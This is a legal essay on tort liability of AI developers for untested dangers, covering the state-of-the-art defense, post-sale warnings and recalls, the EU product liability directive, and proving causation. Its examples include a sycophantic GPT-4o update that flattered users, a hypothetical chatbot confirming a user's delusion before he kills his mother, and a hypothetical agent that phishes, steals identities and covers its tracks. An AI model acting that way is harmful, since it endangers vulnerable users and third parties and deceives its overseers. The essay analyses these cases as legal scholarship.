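An industry could keep a danger undiscoverable by not researching it. Testing for a danger is reasonable when there is some reason to suspect it and some method of looking for it, and both usually come from earlier research. If no company studies whether months of conversation make users emotionally dependent on a model, nobody will develop a good measure of dependence, and there will be few findings to suggest a problem. Each company can then say that a reasonable developer would not have looked.

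Pashman saw this problem in 1982 and concluded that courts should drop the defense. Comment m offers a partial solution. The court decides which tests companies should have run, so a company cannot excuse itself by showing that all the others skipped the same test, provided that a workable method existed. But if the method had not yet been invented, the plaintiff will struggle to argue that the test was reasonable to expect.

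When nobody has run the test, the outcome of the case may depend on who has to prove what it would have found. Greaney cited an earlier Massachusetts decision under which a failure to test is irrelevant unless the test would have produced useful information. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected the town of Westport's warranty claim against Monsanto over toxic chemicals called PCBs. According to a summary by the law firm Nutter, the town had failed to show that Monsanto knew of the health risks at the relevant time. Under *Feldman*, by contrast, the manufacturer would have had to prove that it could not have obtained the information. The *Feldman* rule is better for frontier models, because often only the developer could have run the test.

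California may be less favorable to plaintiffs, which matters because several of the largest developers have their headquarters there. Panelli defined a knowable risk as one that could be known from the best scientific knowledge "generally recognized and prevailing" at the time. *Valentine* supports the same conclusion, because the court refused to base liability on tests that nobody had done.

### What hindsight liability would change

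It costs money to produce information about risk. Horvath, a legal scholar who has studied lawsuits over medical devices, argues that injured patients can give manufacturers a reason to spend that money by suing, but that the way courts apply comment k is weakening this incentive. A hypothetical example shows how the choice of rule affects a developer's decision.

Suppose a developer could run a $1 million study before release that would reveal a particular danger, if it exists, in time to fix it cheaply. The danger has a one in ten chance of existing, and if left unfixed it would cause $50 million of injuries. The study would prevent $5 million of harm on average, so it is well worth its cost.

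- If the developer is liable only for dangers it actually knew about, it saves $1 million by skipping the study and expects to pay nothing.
- Under a hindsight rule like *Beshada*'s, it expects to pay $5 million if it skips the study, so it runs it.
- Under comment m, it has the same incentive as under the hindsight rule if courts reliably recognize that a reasonable developer would have run the study. If they recognize this only one time in ten, the expected bill falls to $500,000, and skipping the study becomes the cheaper choice.

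Comment m therefore works only as well as courts can identify, years later, the test a developer should have run. A hindsight rule doesn't require courts to do this, but it also makes the developer pay for dangers that no study could have found. Pashman accepted this as a form of insurance, funded through higher prices. The developer can reduce its liability for those dangers only by releasing fewer models or limiting their use, which would also deprive people of useful models.

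### The development-risk defense in Europe

European law starts from liability without fault but allows an exemption, usually called the development-risk defense. The current version is in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which covers defective products. The directive defines software as a product, whereas American courts must settle that question themselves. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, a date officially corrected in May 2026 from December 9.

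To use the exemption, a company must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge". What the company itself knew does not matter. Unlike comment m, the exemption does not mention reasonable testing, so on its wording a developer could lose the defense because a test was possible, even if few careful companies would have paid for it. The circularity remains, since a neglected field has little objective knowledge, but the burden of proof is on the developer.

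The relevant date may also be much later than under the American warning cases. The exemption refers to knowledge at release "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control", and a manufacturer has control if it can supply software updates. OpenAI could replace ChatGPT's model over a few days, so it would keep control for as long as it ran the service. If scientists learned to detect a defect six months after release, the defense could fail against claims by people injured after that. A developer might argue that the word "or" lets it rely on knowledge at release alone, but the reference to control would then have little effect for a product released in the ordinary way.

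A separate exemption covers defects that arose only after release. Developers cannot use it for defects caused by updates within their control, or by the lack of an update needed for safety. They may still argue that such a defect was undiscoverable.

Each member state must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and may depart from the development-risk defense. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), defense lawyers at Reed Smith, reported in September that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and that twelve other countries had drafts. Most drafts keep the defense. Finland plans to keep excluding it, Hungary restricts it for medicines used as instructed, and Germany keeps an existing exception for genetically engineered products. In Finland, a developer could therefore be liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered, which is close to the rule in *Beshada*.

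### Behavior that nobody can predict

A developer may run every evaluation a careful company would run and still release a frontier model that does something nobody foresaw. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* is due to appear in 2027, argues that negligence law cannot cover such cases and that strict liability should. To prove negligence, a plaintiff normally has to identify something a careful developer would have done differently, and there may be nothing to identify if the developer took every known precaution.

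Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. A developer that knows its model sometimes behaves unpredictably knows of a risk, even if it does not know what form the harm will take. A jury can ask whether the benefits of release justified that risk. He prefers this negligence test to strict liability partly because a frontier model also benefits people who never pay the developer. A developer that had to pay for every injury, but could not charge for all of those benefits, might withhold a model that would do far more good than harm.

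Ramakrishnan concedes that carelessness can be expensive to prove. In one of his examples, a chatbot confirms a psychotic user's delusion that his mother is plotting to kill him, and the user kills her. Ramakrishnan thinks the plaintiff could probably find enough evidence of negligence, but that the cost of finding it might discourage the suit or reduce the settlement. He therefore proposes letting the jury find the developer negligent solely because the model plainly malfunctioned. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care. Like Schreiber's rule in *Feldman*, this version would put the burden on the party with the better information.

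Ramakrishnan's reply answers the claim that negligence law doesn't cover unpredictable behavior. Ramakrishnan's approach would also reward investigation, because a developer that has tested widely has a better case that the remaining risk was small. But juries would have the difficult task of weighing the benefits of a model used by millions against a risk that nobody has measured. They might easily decide that releasing a popular and useful model was reasonable, especially if its developer had tested it about as thoroughly as competitors tested theirs. The injured person would then recover nothing, whereas under Weil's approach the developer would pay even though it had been right to release the model.

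## Does the duty continue after release?

The state-of-the-art defense covers what a company could have known when it sold its product, but it does not excuse failing to warn people about dangers the company discovers later. The Iowa Legislature wrote this limit into its state-of-the-art statute. Most states now impose some duty to warn after a sale, but courts hardly ever require a recall. Judges developed both rules for machines that had left the factory and often changed hands, whereas some AI models never leave the developer's computers.

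### From Buick's brakes to falling cultivator wings

The leading case, *Comstock v. General Motors Corp* (1959), involved another faulty Buick. Justice Edwards of the Michigan Supreme Court wrote that the power brakes on 1953 Buicks began failing within weeks of their introduction, usually because a seal hardened and let the fluid escape. Buick redesigned the part, sent dealers almost 8,000 replacement kits in the last quarter of 1953, and paid for the repairs. Dealers were supposed to fix any affected car that came in, but nobody told the owners. Clifford Wentworth, the assistant service manager at one dealership, testified that Buick had forbidden him to write to them. "It was a hush thing," he said. Buick's general service manager said that contacting owners was up to the dealers, and that Buick did not know who all the owners were.

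In January 1954 an owner brought Wentworth a Buick whose brakes had failed the day before. Wentworth forgot about the brakes, drove the car toward a service stall and hit a mechanic, Robert Comstock, whose crushed leg had to be amputated. Edwards accepted that a jury might find Buick's original testing reasonable and the failure unforeseeable. But he concluded that General Motors had to warn owners promptly once it learned of a hidden defect that endangered lives.

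Courts in Kansas and Iowa considered this question in the 1990s, in two cases about Wil-Rich farm cultivators. The cultivators' wings folded upright for transport, and a metal pin held each wing in place in case the hydraulics failed. If the hydraulics had failed, the wing would fall on whoever pulled out the pin. One fell on Ryan Patton in April 1990 and another on Leo Lovick in May 1993.

According to Justice Cady of the Iowa Supreme Court in *Lovick v. Wil-Rich* (1999), Wil-Rich had made about 35,000 of the cultivators. It received its first report of a falling wing in 1983 and eventually learned of nine such accidents. Also in 1983, its competitor Deere began tracing owners of similar Deere machines to offer them a safety latch. Wil-Rich found out about Deere's program in 1987 and put a better warning on new cultivators in 1988, but it did not try to reach existing owners until 1994,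 mainly because they were hard to find.

In *Patton v. Hutchinson Wil-Rich Mfg. Co.* (1993), the Kansas Supreme Court recognized a duty to warn past buyers of a defect, but only if the defect was life-threatening, it was present but unforeseeable at the time of sale, and the manufacturer could readily trace the buyers. It said courts should consider factors including how many people were in danger, the cost of contacting them, and whether the manufacturer had an ongoing relationship with them. Manufacturers would have a reasonable time to warn buyers after discovering the defect, and would not have to tell them about every later safety improvement.

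The jury in Lovick v. Wil-Rich awarded about $2 million, including $500,000 in punitive damages. The Iowa Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had told jurors little more than that Wil-Rich had to warn people if it learned the cultivator was dangerous. Jurors also needed to consider how hard it is to warn people about a product the company no longer controls, so the court adopted section 10 of the 1998 Restatement.

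### What a seller should know after the sale

Under section 10, a seller is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after the sale if a reasonable person in its position would have given a warning. A reasonable person would do so if all of these conditions hold:

1. The product is dangerous enough to create a substantial risk of injury or property damage, and the seller knows this or "reasonably should know" it.
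2. The seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they do not know about the risk.
3. The seller can communicate a warning effectively, and the people who receive it can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of giving a warning.

This is broader than the Kansas rule, because the danger need not be life-threatening and the product need not have been defective when sold.

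Any duty to investigate comes from the words "reasonably should know" in section 10. Under comment c, constant monitoring of products in use is usually too burdensome to require, but a seller with reasonable grounds to suspect a new risk may have to investigate, especially if the risk is great. The comment makes an exception for prescription drugs and medical devices. Courts have traditionally required their makers to keep testing and monitoring them after sale.

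Judge Renner had drawn a similar line in *Kociemba*, the contraceptive device case. He rejected a separate claim for failure to test but accepted that a continuing duty to warn could include a continuing duty to test. Renner wrote that a manufacturer with no information about a danger has no duty to keep testing, in a passage quoted in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (Steenson, 1998). If the manufacturer receives "sufficient credible information" that a product in use may be dangerous, it should test to learn how serious the danger is, then issue a warning or a recall. He limited this duty to special cases in which the company knew of a problem, was still selling or advertising the product, and already had a duty to warn.

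Information can also reach a company without reaching the people who could act on it. Roderick Jenks was seriously injured in 2006 when he fell from the back of a golf car at a racetrack. Three years earlier, the family of someone killed in a similar fall had asked the manufacturer, Textron, to put a warning on the back of its cars. One of Textron's lawyers asked for more details but apparently did not pass the request on within the company. In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire predicted that the state would adopt section 10 and allowed the claim to go to trial. An AI developer that left reports of delusional users in a customer-support queue might face a similar claim.

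Comment c would cover most cases in which a company suspects a risk but fails to measure it. OpenAI's staff, for example, had already discussed sycophancy, so they had grounds to look for it in use. Comment c may not cover risks that nobody has thought of, because a company that need not monitor constantly may never come across grounds to suspect them.

### Courts that refuse or narrow the duty

Henderson and Twerski, the two professors who drafted the 1998 Restatement, had misgivings about a duty to give post-sale warnings. The lawyer Kenneth Ross (2003), in *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements*, quotes them calling it "timeless" and a "monster duty." Under such a duty, a manufacturer could be responsible for every machine it ever made.

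According to the law firm Riker's *After The Sale* (2016), some states have rejected the duty because finding current owners is burdensome, especially for consumer products. The defense firm Johnson & Bell reports that Illinois's highest court overturned a verdict but left open the possibility of such a duty. Pennsylvania's highest court required a helicopter manufacturer to warn owners about a defective part, but as Six recounts in *Patton*, a federal court refused to extend that ruling to forklifts, which are much more common and often change hands.

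This objection loses its force if the company knows who has the product. In a New Jersey case that Riker describes, a man bought a 1965 snow thrower at a garage sale in 1986 and asked the manufacturer for any information about it. The company sent the original manuals but not its newer literature, which had clearer warnings about hidden blades. The blades later severed his teenage son's fingers. The court had "no hesitation" in finding a duty to warn an owner whose identity the manufacturer knew.

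### Why courts leave recalls to regulators

A warning leaves the dangerous product in use. But under section 11 of the Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government has specifically required a recall or the seller has started one voluntarily. In either case, the plaintiff must also show that the seller did not carry out the recall with reasonable care. Steenson adds that an agency's unused power to order recalls is not enough. Regulators do order recalls, most familiarly of cars.

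The Restatement relies heavily on *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc* (1995), in which Justice Riley wrote for a majority of the Michigan Supreme Court. In 1986, Michael Gregory was using a machine that bends sheet metal, made by Cincinnati in 1964, when it crushed his thumb. The trial judge told jurors that a manufacturer must take reasonable steps to correct a design defect it learns of after the sale, and they awarded Gregory $1 million.

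Riley ordered a new trial. Evidence about what the company did over the next 22 years could lead jurors to judge a 1964 design by later technology. A recall duty would also add nothing to an ordinary design claim, because a manufacturer that should have known of the danger in 1964 was already liable. Agencies and legislatures were better placed than courts to weigh the cost of finding and repairing old machines. If manufacturers had to upgrade old products whenever they developed a safer design, they would have less reason to develop one.

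Riley's point about ordinary design claims is convincing only when the manufacturer could have discovered the danger before the sale. If nobody could have, the injured person may have no design claim, so a duty to repair or recall would add a great deal of protection. Riley expressly left open whether such a duty could follow from a hidden defect like the one in *Comstock*. An AI developer that discovers a danger only after release could be in that position.

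She also acknowledged that a few courts, mostly in aircraft cases, had made exceptions and required repairs because the manufacturer had taken on the task or had a "special, controlling relationship" with the owner. In a Texas case, a helicopter manufacturer had decided to replace an older type of rotor blade, and its authorized service station had control of the helicopter after the safer blades became available. Cincinnati had made two service calls and sent roughly thirty mailings, which was far less than either exception required.

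### A model on the developer's own computers

GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's own systems, so ChatGPT's users never had a copy of it. A developer that hosts a model this way can log conversations, patch the model or withdraw it. Such a developer would therefore meet most of section 10's conditions more easily than Wil-Rich did.

Wil-Rich learned about accidents only when somebody reported them, but a hosting developer may have a record of the harmful conversation itself. So the main reason for not requiring constant monitoring, that products scatter once sold, is weak here. The developer still does not know everything in its logs, because nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations. It needs software to sort them, and someone has to decide what the software should look for. A program that counts flattering replies would not reveal that users were becoming emotionally dependent. Logs are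 most useful for a risk that someone already suspects, which is also when comment c most clearly calls for an investigation.

The developer can identify most of the people it needs to warn because they have accounts. It may not know the customers of other businesses that build the model into their products, but it could warn those businesses instead, much as *Patton* allowed manufacturers in some cases to notify dealers. It could also reasonably assume that most users are unaware of the risk, since someone who enjoys a model's praise has little reason to suspect a fault.

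Warning users is easy too, because the developer can show them a notice the next time they open the app. The cost barely rises with the number of users, whereas a manufacturer that has to write to owners pays for every letter. However, a user whom the model has encouraged in a delusion may ignore the notice, and a notice to users doesn't warn other people they might hurt. A single notice is a small burden, but people stop reading notices if they see too many, so the developer should save them for substantial risks.

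How long a developer may wait to warn users also depends on how quickly it can reach them. Suppose the hypothetical ChatGPT user stopped his medication on Monday, April 28, 2025. He could argue that by Sunday night, when OpenAI changed the model's instructions, it knew enough to warn every user. OpenAI could reply that *Patton* gives a manufacturer a reasonable time to warn after it discovers a danger, and that it was already removing the update. A farm-equipment company might reasonably need months to find its customers, but a court might give a developer that hosts its model only days or hours.

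Patching or withdrawing the model would protect people better than a notice. Section 11 would require neither unless the government ordered it or the developer had already begun. But several of Riley's reasons are weak for a hosted model. The developer has no machines to locate and never gave up control, so a court that followed *Gregory* could reasonably apply the exception for a controlling relationship. Riley's point about institutions still has some force, because withdrawing a model can disrupt businesses that depend on it, and a jury hearing one person's injury claim is poorly placed to weigh that disruption.

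A developer that voluntarily begins a withdrawal must also carry it out carefully. If it restored the safer version in its own app but carelessly left the dangerous one running for business customers, someone injured by one of those customers' products could rely on section 11. Under the same rule, a developer that withdrew nothing would not be liable for failing to recall, which is odd given how easy withdrawal is.

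### A model that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of these advantages. It cannot see what people do with their copies, so it depends on complaints, news stories, outside researchers and any incident reports required by AI statutes to learn about harm. But it can still test its own copy. Every unmodified copy has the same weights, so a dangerous tendency found in the laboratory is likely to be present in all of them. Wil-Rich could not have learned as much about a worn linkage on an old cultivator by examining a new one. It is therefore reasonable to expect the developer to investigate when outsiders give it good grounds for suspicion, however little it can see of the model's use.

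The developer may not know who downloaded the model, or who is using products that others have built with it. At little cost, it can post a warning where people get the model and write to the companies it knows are offering it, which can then switch to a safer version. But a warning won't deter someone who downloaded the model to write malicious software, because that person wants the dangerous capability. A warning would help the victims only if they could do something to protect themselves.

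Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can publish a corrected version and ask them to delete the old one, but it cannot make them do so. A court-ordered recall would therefore mostly amount to another warning. Testing before publication matters most for capabilities that someone could use to cause severe harm, because people likely to misuse them are the least likely to install the correction.

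### Is an update a new sale?

Section 10 concerns what a company does after a sale, but it is unclear when a hosted model is sold. The ordinary rules on defective products apply to anyone "selling or otherwise distributing" them, so they could cover a free service if courts accept that a model is a product. A court could treat the first release as the only sale, treat every update as a new sale, or decide that the developer distributes the model for as long as it lets people use it.

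Treating only the first release as a sale would be hard to defend. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, but the update that made it so sycophantic came almost a year later. If only the first release counted, OpenAI would owe users at most a post-sale warning about behavior it had just introduced. Treating the update as a new sale would require OpenAI to meet the ordinary design and warning standards on the day it released the update, including comment m's requirement of reasonable testing.

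However, a rule that counted only updates would favor developers that neglect their models. A developer that patched its model would be judged by what it should have known on the date of the patch, while a developer that left a dangerous model alone could rely on what it knew years earlier. Courts could avoid this by treating a hosted model as continuously distributed. Kansas already has a similar rule for prescription drugs. Six explains in *Patton* that as long as a company markets a drug, it must warn doctors about side effects that it knows or should know about.

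That rule suits warnings about hosted models, because the developer can revise them at any time. It works less well for design. If courts continually judged an old model against the latest safety techniques, developers would in effect have to keep upgrading it, which is the duty the court refused to create in *Gregory*. Developers might instead shut down older models that people still find useful. A sensible compromise would be to require developers to update warnings continuously, but to redesign or withdraw a model only for serious dangers.

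The dates are clearer for downloadable models. A new version is a new distribution to the people who download it, while section 10 still governs copies already in circulation. The developer may also have to tell existing users that a safer version exists. Steenson quotes a note in which the Restatement's drafters suggest that sellers may sometimes have to tell buyers about a practical safety improvement when a newly discovered risk is serious.

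### Monitoring and privacy

A developer that inspects conversations may learn about a user's illness, marriage or legal trouble, whereas a manufacturer that inspects cultivators in use learns about machines. This loss of privacy is a real drawback of monitoring, and it falls mostly on users. Section 10's last condition mentions only the burden of providing a warning, but a court deciding what a developer should have known could consider privacy as part of reasonable care.

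Monitoring conflicts most with privacy when harms develop slowly. To find out whether people are becoming dependent on a model, a developer would have to follow the same individuals for months, keeping and linking their conversations. Detecting a sudden change, such as the April 2025 flattery, requires keeping much less data. A developer could use software to score a random sample of replies, then keep the totals and discard the text.

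Comment c suggests that developers could reasonably limit what they routinely collect to anonymous totals and users' complaints, and examine individual conversations when those gave grounds for suspicion. There would be strict limits on who could read those conversations. This approach would miss some harms that leave no trace in the totals. A developer could also abuse it by deleting records in the name of privacy when its real aim was to avoid learning about injuries. A court could ask whether the developer had looked for harms in a less intrusive way, such as by paying volunteers to share several months of their conversations with researchers.

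## How can a victim prove that a missing test caused the harm?

A court may decide that a developer should have tested its model for some danger and did not. In an ordinary negligence claim, the injured person must still prove that the missing test made a difference in order to recover anything. This requires showing what would have happened if the developer had run the test, which nobody can observe directly.

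### Four steps

The plaintiff's argument has four steps, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. A careful developer would have run the test.
2. The test would have revealed the danger.
3. The developer would then have changed the model, warned people or held back the release.
4. That response would have prevented this particular injury.

American civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. Suppose the plaintiff's argument has four steps, and the evidence makes each one 80 percent likely if the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. The plaintiff would need about 84 percent at each step to get the whole argument above 50 percent.

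Courts rarely multiply probabilities this way. Judges usually tell jurors to decide each element of a claim separately. Whether a careful developer would have run the test is a question of breach, and the other three steps concern causation. If each step is 80 percent likely, the plaintiff proves breach at 80 percent and causation at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent, and narrowly wins. At 75 percent per step, causation drops to 42 percent and the plaintiff loses. Jurors probably judge the story as a whole, but a judge can end the case before they decide it if the evidence on any step is too weak.

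The hypothetical ChatGPT user who stopped his medication has a fairly strong case that OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy and that a test would have found it. It is less clear what OpenAI would have done with the result. The company launched the GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease, but withdrew it within days of seeing how the model behaved with the public. The user may find it hardest to prove that he would have kept taking his medication if the model had been less agreeable, since he was already thinking of stopping.

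In failure-to-warn claims, courts applying comment m treat a company as knowing what reasonable testing would reveal, so it could hardly defend itself by saying that it would have ignored the result. The plaintiff must still prove what the test would have shown and that a warning would have helped.

### The study that Ortho did not run

Cinderella Jones took the contraceptive pill Ortho-Novum SQ for six months, until January 1971. Later that year, doctors found a precancerous condition of her cervix. It had developed in about 14 months, though her experts said it normally took 86. California's Court of Appeal considered her claim in *Jones v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1985).

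One of Jones's experts, Don Catlin, had reviewed the trials of the pill before it went on sale. Among about 7,900 women he found 18 cases of the condition, where he would have expected about two. Taken at face value, those figures mean the pill was responsible for roughly 16 of the 18 cases, or 89 percent. Many courts have since accepted evidence that a product more than doubles the risk of a disease as enough to show that it probably caused a given case. Yet Catlin put the chance that the pill had contributed to Jones's condition below 50 percent. He may have been right to be cautious, because women in a trial may have more smear tests than other women, which would reveal more cases. Another study had found that oral contraceptives sped up the disease, but only after five or six years of use.

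Jones argued that federal rules had required Ortho to study whether the pill caused this condition. Without that study, she said, no expert could give her the opinion she needed, so Ortho should have to prove that the pill had not caused her condition. She relied on *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). In that case, a father and son drowned in a motel pool that unlawfully had no lifeguard, and nobody saw it happen. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that a lifeguard would not have saved them, because the lack of a lifeguard was why nobody knew what had happened.

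For Compton, the crucial difference was that everyone knew the father and son had drowned in the motel's pool, but nobody had shown that Ortho's pill had caused Jones's condition. He refused to presume that the missing studies "would have established that defendant's product causes cancer", and affirmed the trial judge's decision to end the case without a jury verdict. The trial judge had also found that Ortho broke no federal rule, so Compton could have rejected Jones's argument on that ground alone.

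Other courts have taken a similar view. In a 1980 Kansas case about an anesthetic, listed by Bexis, the court said a plaintiff must prove that further tests would have produced results conclusive enough to support a different warning. A California appeals court approved the standard of proof in *Jones* in *Waller v. FCA US* (2020), according to a passage reproduced by Alexi, a legal research company. In 2022 another California court held that this standard binds only the side with the burden of proof. The plaintiff's expert must therefore say that the model was probably responsible, while a developer's expert may tell jurors about other causes that are merely possible.

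Compton's caution is partly reasonable. Most studies of whether a drug causes a particular disease would presumably find that it does not, so a company that had to pay whenever it had skipped one would often be compensating people for diseases its drug had not caused. But his rule is harshest on plaintiffs when the company has done the least research. He also said that Jones's argument lacked an "evidentiary starting point", and Ortho's own trials arguably provided one. A court could require some independent sign of danger, such as those 18 cases, and then shift the burden of proof to a company that had failed to investigate it.

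Some chatbot cases may more closely resemble *Haft*. If the ChatGPT user's log shows that the model praised his plan the evening before he stopped his medication, the court knows what he was exposed to and can see how it might have influenced him. A claim that months of conversation made someone emotionally dependent would be closer to *Jones*, because the plaintiff would first need evidence that such conversations can cause dependence.

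### How courts relax the proof

Courts have often helped plaintiffs when the defendant's own carelessness left the evidence incomplete. Ramakrishnan describes *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers*, a 1962 federal appeals case in which a ship's captain did not try to rescue a missing crewman. The crewman had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was gone. Nobody could show that a search would probably have found him alive, but the court still held the defendant liable for full damages. The missing search is a good analogy for a test that was never run, although a developer, unlike the captain, may not know what to look for.

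*Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) was also about a risk nobody had studied. In 1989 Patricia Zuchowicz filled a prescription at a Navy hospital pharmacy with mistaken instructions to take 1,600 milligrams of the drug Danocrine a day, twice the maximum recommended dose. She developed a rare, fatal lung disease and died in 1991. Researchers had not formally studied such high doses, and very few women had ever taken them. The government admitted carelessness but argued that nobody had previously linked the drug to the disease.

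Judge Calabresi, writing for a federal appeals court applying Connecticut law, upheld an award of just over $1 million. He first asked whether the drug had caused the disease. A lung specialist had ruled out the other drugs known to cause it and testified that the timing fitted. Calabresi then asked whether the overdose was the cause, since the drug might have had the same effect at the normal dose. He relied on a general rule that if conduct is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury or trial judge may infer that the carelessness caused it. The defendant then has to produce evidence that it did not. For example, a driver who had no lights on at night and hit another car might show that the moon was full.

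Calabresi's explanation of why an overdose is careless could help people injured by AI models. The FDA approves drugs only up to the doses that researchers have tested extensively, because there is no basis for thinking that the benefits of higher doses outweigh the risks. A plaintiff could make the same argument about a model released without tests for an obvious danger. However, an overdose harms the patient directly, while skipping a test only makes a developer more likely to release a dangerous model. Abraham (2013), a torts scholar, warns that judges often have only intuition to guide them when deciding which accidents belong to which kind of carelessness.

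*Zuchowicz* is consistent with *Jones* because Zuchowicz's experts had persuaded the trial judge that the drug caused her disease, whereas Jones's experts could not. Before asking a jury to infer that the missing test caused the harm, the ChatGPT user would likewise have to show that the model's praise led him to stop his medication.

In failure-to-warn cases, many courts apply a "heeding presumption", meaning they assume the plaintiff would have followed an adequate warning. But a federal court applying California law refused to use the presumption in *Motus v. Pfizer* (2001), according to Plaintiff Magazine's *A warning about your failure-to-warn case*. The magazine also describes a case in which the plaintiffs lost because they had no evidence that a gas company's warning would have reached them. A ChatGPT user could easily show that a warning would have reached him, since OpenAI can put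 a notice on the screen. But the presumption would not help him prove what a test would have found.

California's Supreme Court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), though it was solving a different problem. The plaintiffs said they had developed cancer or precancerous growths because their mothers had taken DES, a drug sold to prevent miscarriages. Many companies had made DES, and years later the daughters could not tell whose pills their mothers had taken. The court let them sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills in question.

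Market-share liability seems useful only in a narrow set of AI cases, though Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, considers it "extremely apt" for AI. An account or log will usually identify the model that a chatbot user was talking to. It is harder to identify the model when a criminal has used a downloaded one, but two developers' models can differ greatly in how much they help an attacker, whereas DES pills were essentially the same whoever made them. When models differ that much, market share would be a poor measure of responsibility.

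The law professor Margaret Berger proposed a more radical change in *Eliminating General Causation* (1997). Someone who blames a chemical or drug for an illness must normally prove that it can cause that illness, which lawyers call general causation, and that it did so in their case. Berger wanted to drop the first requirement and make companies liable for failing to provide substantial information about risk. Under her rule, a plaintiff in Jones's position would not have needed the missing study's results if she could show that the company should have done the study.

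Her proposal addresses the unfairness in *Jones*, but companies would also pay some people whose illnesses had nothing to do with their products. A court could reduce that problem by awarding damages in proportion to the probability of causation. Some states already do this when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of recovery. In the example with 80 percent at each step, a plaintiff who had proved breach would receive 51 percent of his losses.

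### Do opaque models make proof impossible?

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favors strict liability, thinks AI makes the problem worse. In Ramakrishnan's account of the argument, nobody can trace how a model's inner workings produced a harmful answer, so it may be very hard to show that more testing would have prevented it. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. Under current Rhode Island law, the victims would have to prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the thefts, "which may not be possible".

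Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill that would remove the need to prove that a missing test caused the harm. Victims would have to prove that the AI agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable, whatever tests it had run. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that strict liability is also easier for courts to apply, because they do not have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field.

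Ramakrishnan replies that courts relax the rules when strict proof would shut out a whole category of people with plausible claims, as they did for asbestos workers with cancer. Judges are also more lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong, and jurors usually decide both questions in a single verdict. He expects that under strict liability judges would probably still weigh carelessness covertly when causation is uncertain. They might instead dismiss more cases for weak proof of causation, though he calls this speculative.

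Ramakrishnan is right that judges have room to help plaintiffs. But the heeding presumption and *Sindell* don't address what a missing test would have found, and on that question *Jones* weighs against the plaintiff in the state where many of these suits are pending. Under Weil's bill, courts would not have to answer that question.

Still, opacity matters less than Weil suggests, because an expert can test how a model behaves without understanding its inner workings. If the developer has kept the model's weights, the expert can run the missing test years later on the exact model the plaintiff used. Jones could not have done anything comparable, since a new study of the pill would have needed thousands of women and many years. A sycophancy test on the April 2025 version of GPT-4o might take an afternoon. The expert would need the same instructions and settings OpenAI used at the time. The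 result would show how the model tends to behave, but not how a particular person would have reacted to a better one.

It is important that developers keep old models and test records, because a court could order a developer to let the plaintiff's expert test a saved model. If the developer had deleted the model after learning of the injury, the court might let jurors assume that the test would have gone badly, which is called an adverse inference. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organization, also covers record-keeping and adverse inferences.

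### Disclosure and presumptions in Europe

The European Union's 2024 directive on defective products makes the claimant's task easier because liability does not require carelessness. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not what the company would have done with a test result. The damage can include medically recognized harm to mental health.

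A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must take account of trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

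A further presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity still makes proof excessively difficult for the claimant. If the claimant can show that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes whichever of them the claimant cannot fully prove. According to the directive's introductory text, a claimant does not have to explain an AI system's inner workings to qualify. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

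These rules help most when the company has the evidence. A disclosure order cannot produce the results of a test that nobody ran, though the rule for complex cases may then make up for the missing evidence. If a court treats a legal duty to test as one of the mandatory safety requirements, skipping the test could itself lead the court to presume a defect.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, under which courts would have presumed causation when a company had not met its obligations. According to the website AI Standard of Care, the Commission withdrew it in February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement among member states. Claims based on carelessness therefore still depend mainly on each country's rules of proof.

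### The chatbot lawsuits

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Megan Garcia alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after becoming deeply attached to chatbots on the company's Character.AI app. In an important early ruling in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. The judge held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. A claim about missing age checks clearly concerns design, but a claim about sycophancy is less certain to qualify, because flattery is both a tendency that training produced and something the chatbot expresses.

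The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, so Garcia did not yet have to prove causation. The company and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so she will never have to prove it in that lawsuit.

Courts disagree about whether other software counts as a product. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 Missouri appeals court ruling that the Lyft app is a product and a 2023 California trial court ruling that social media platforms are not, though the California court allowed negligence claims against them. If California judges treat chatbots the same way, plaintiffs there will have to rely on negligence, which requires all four steps.

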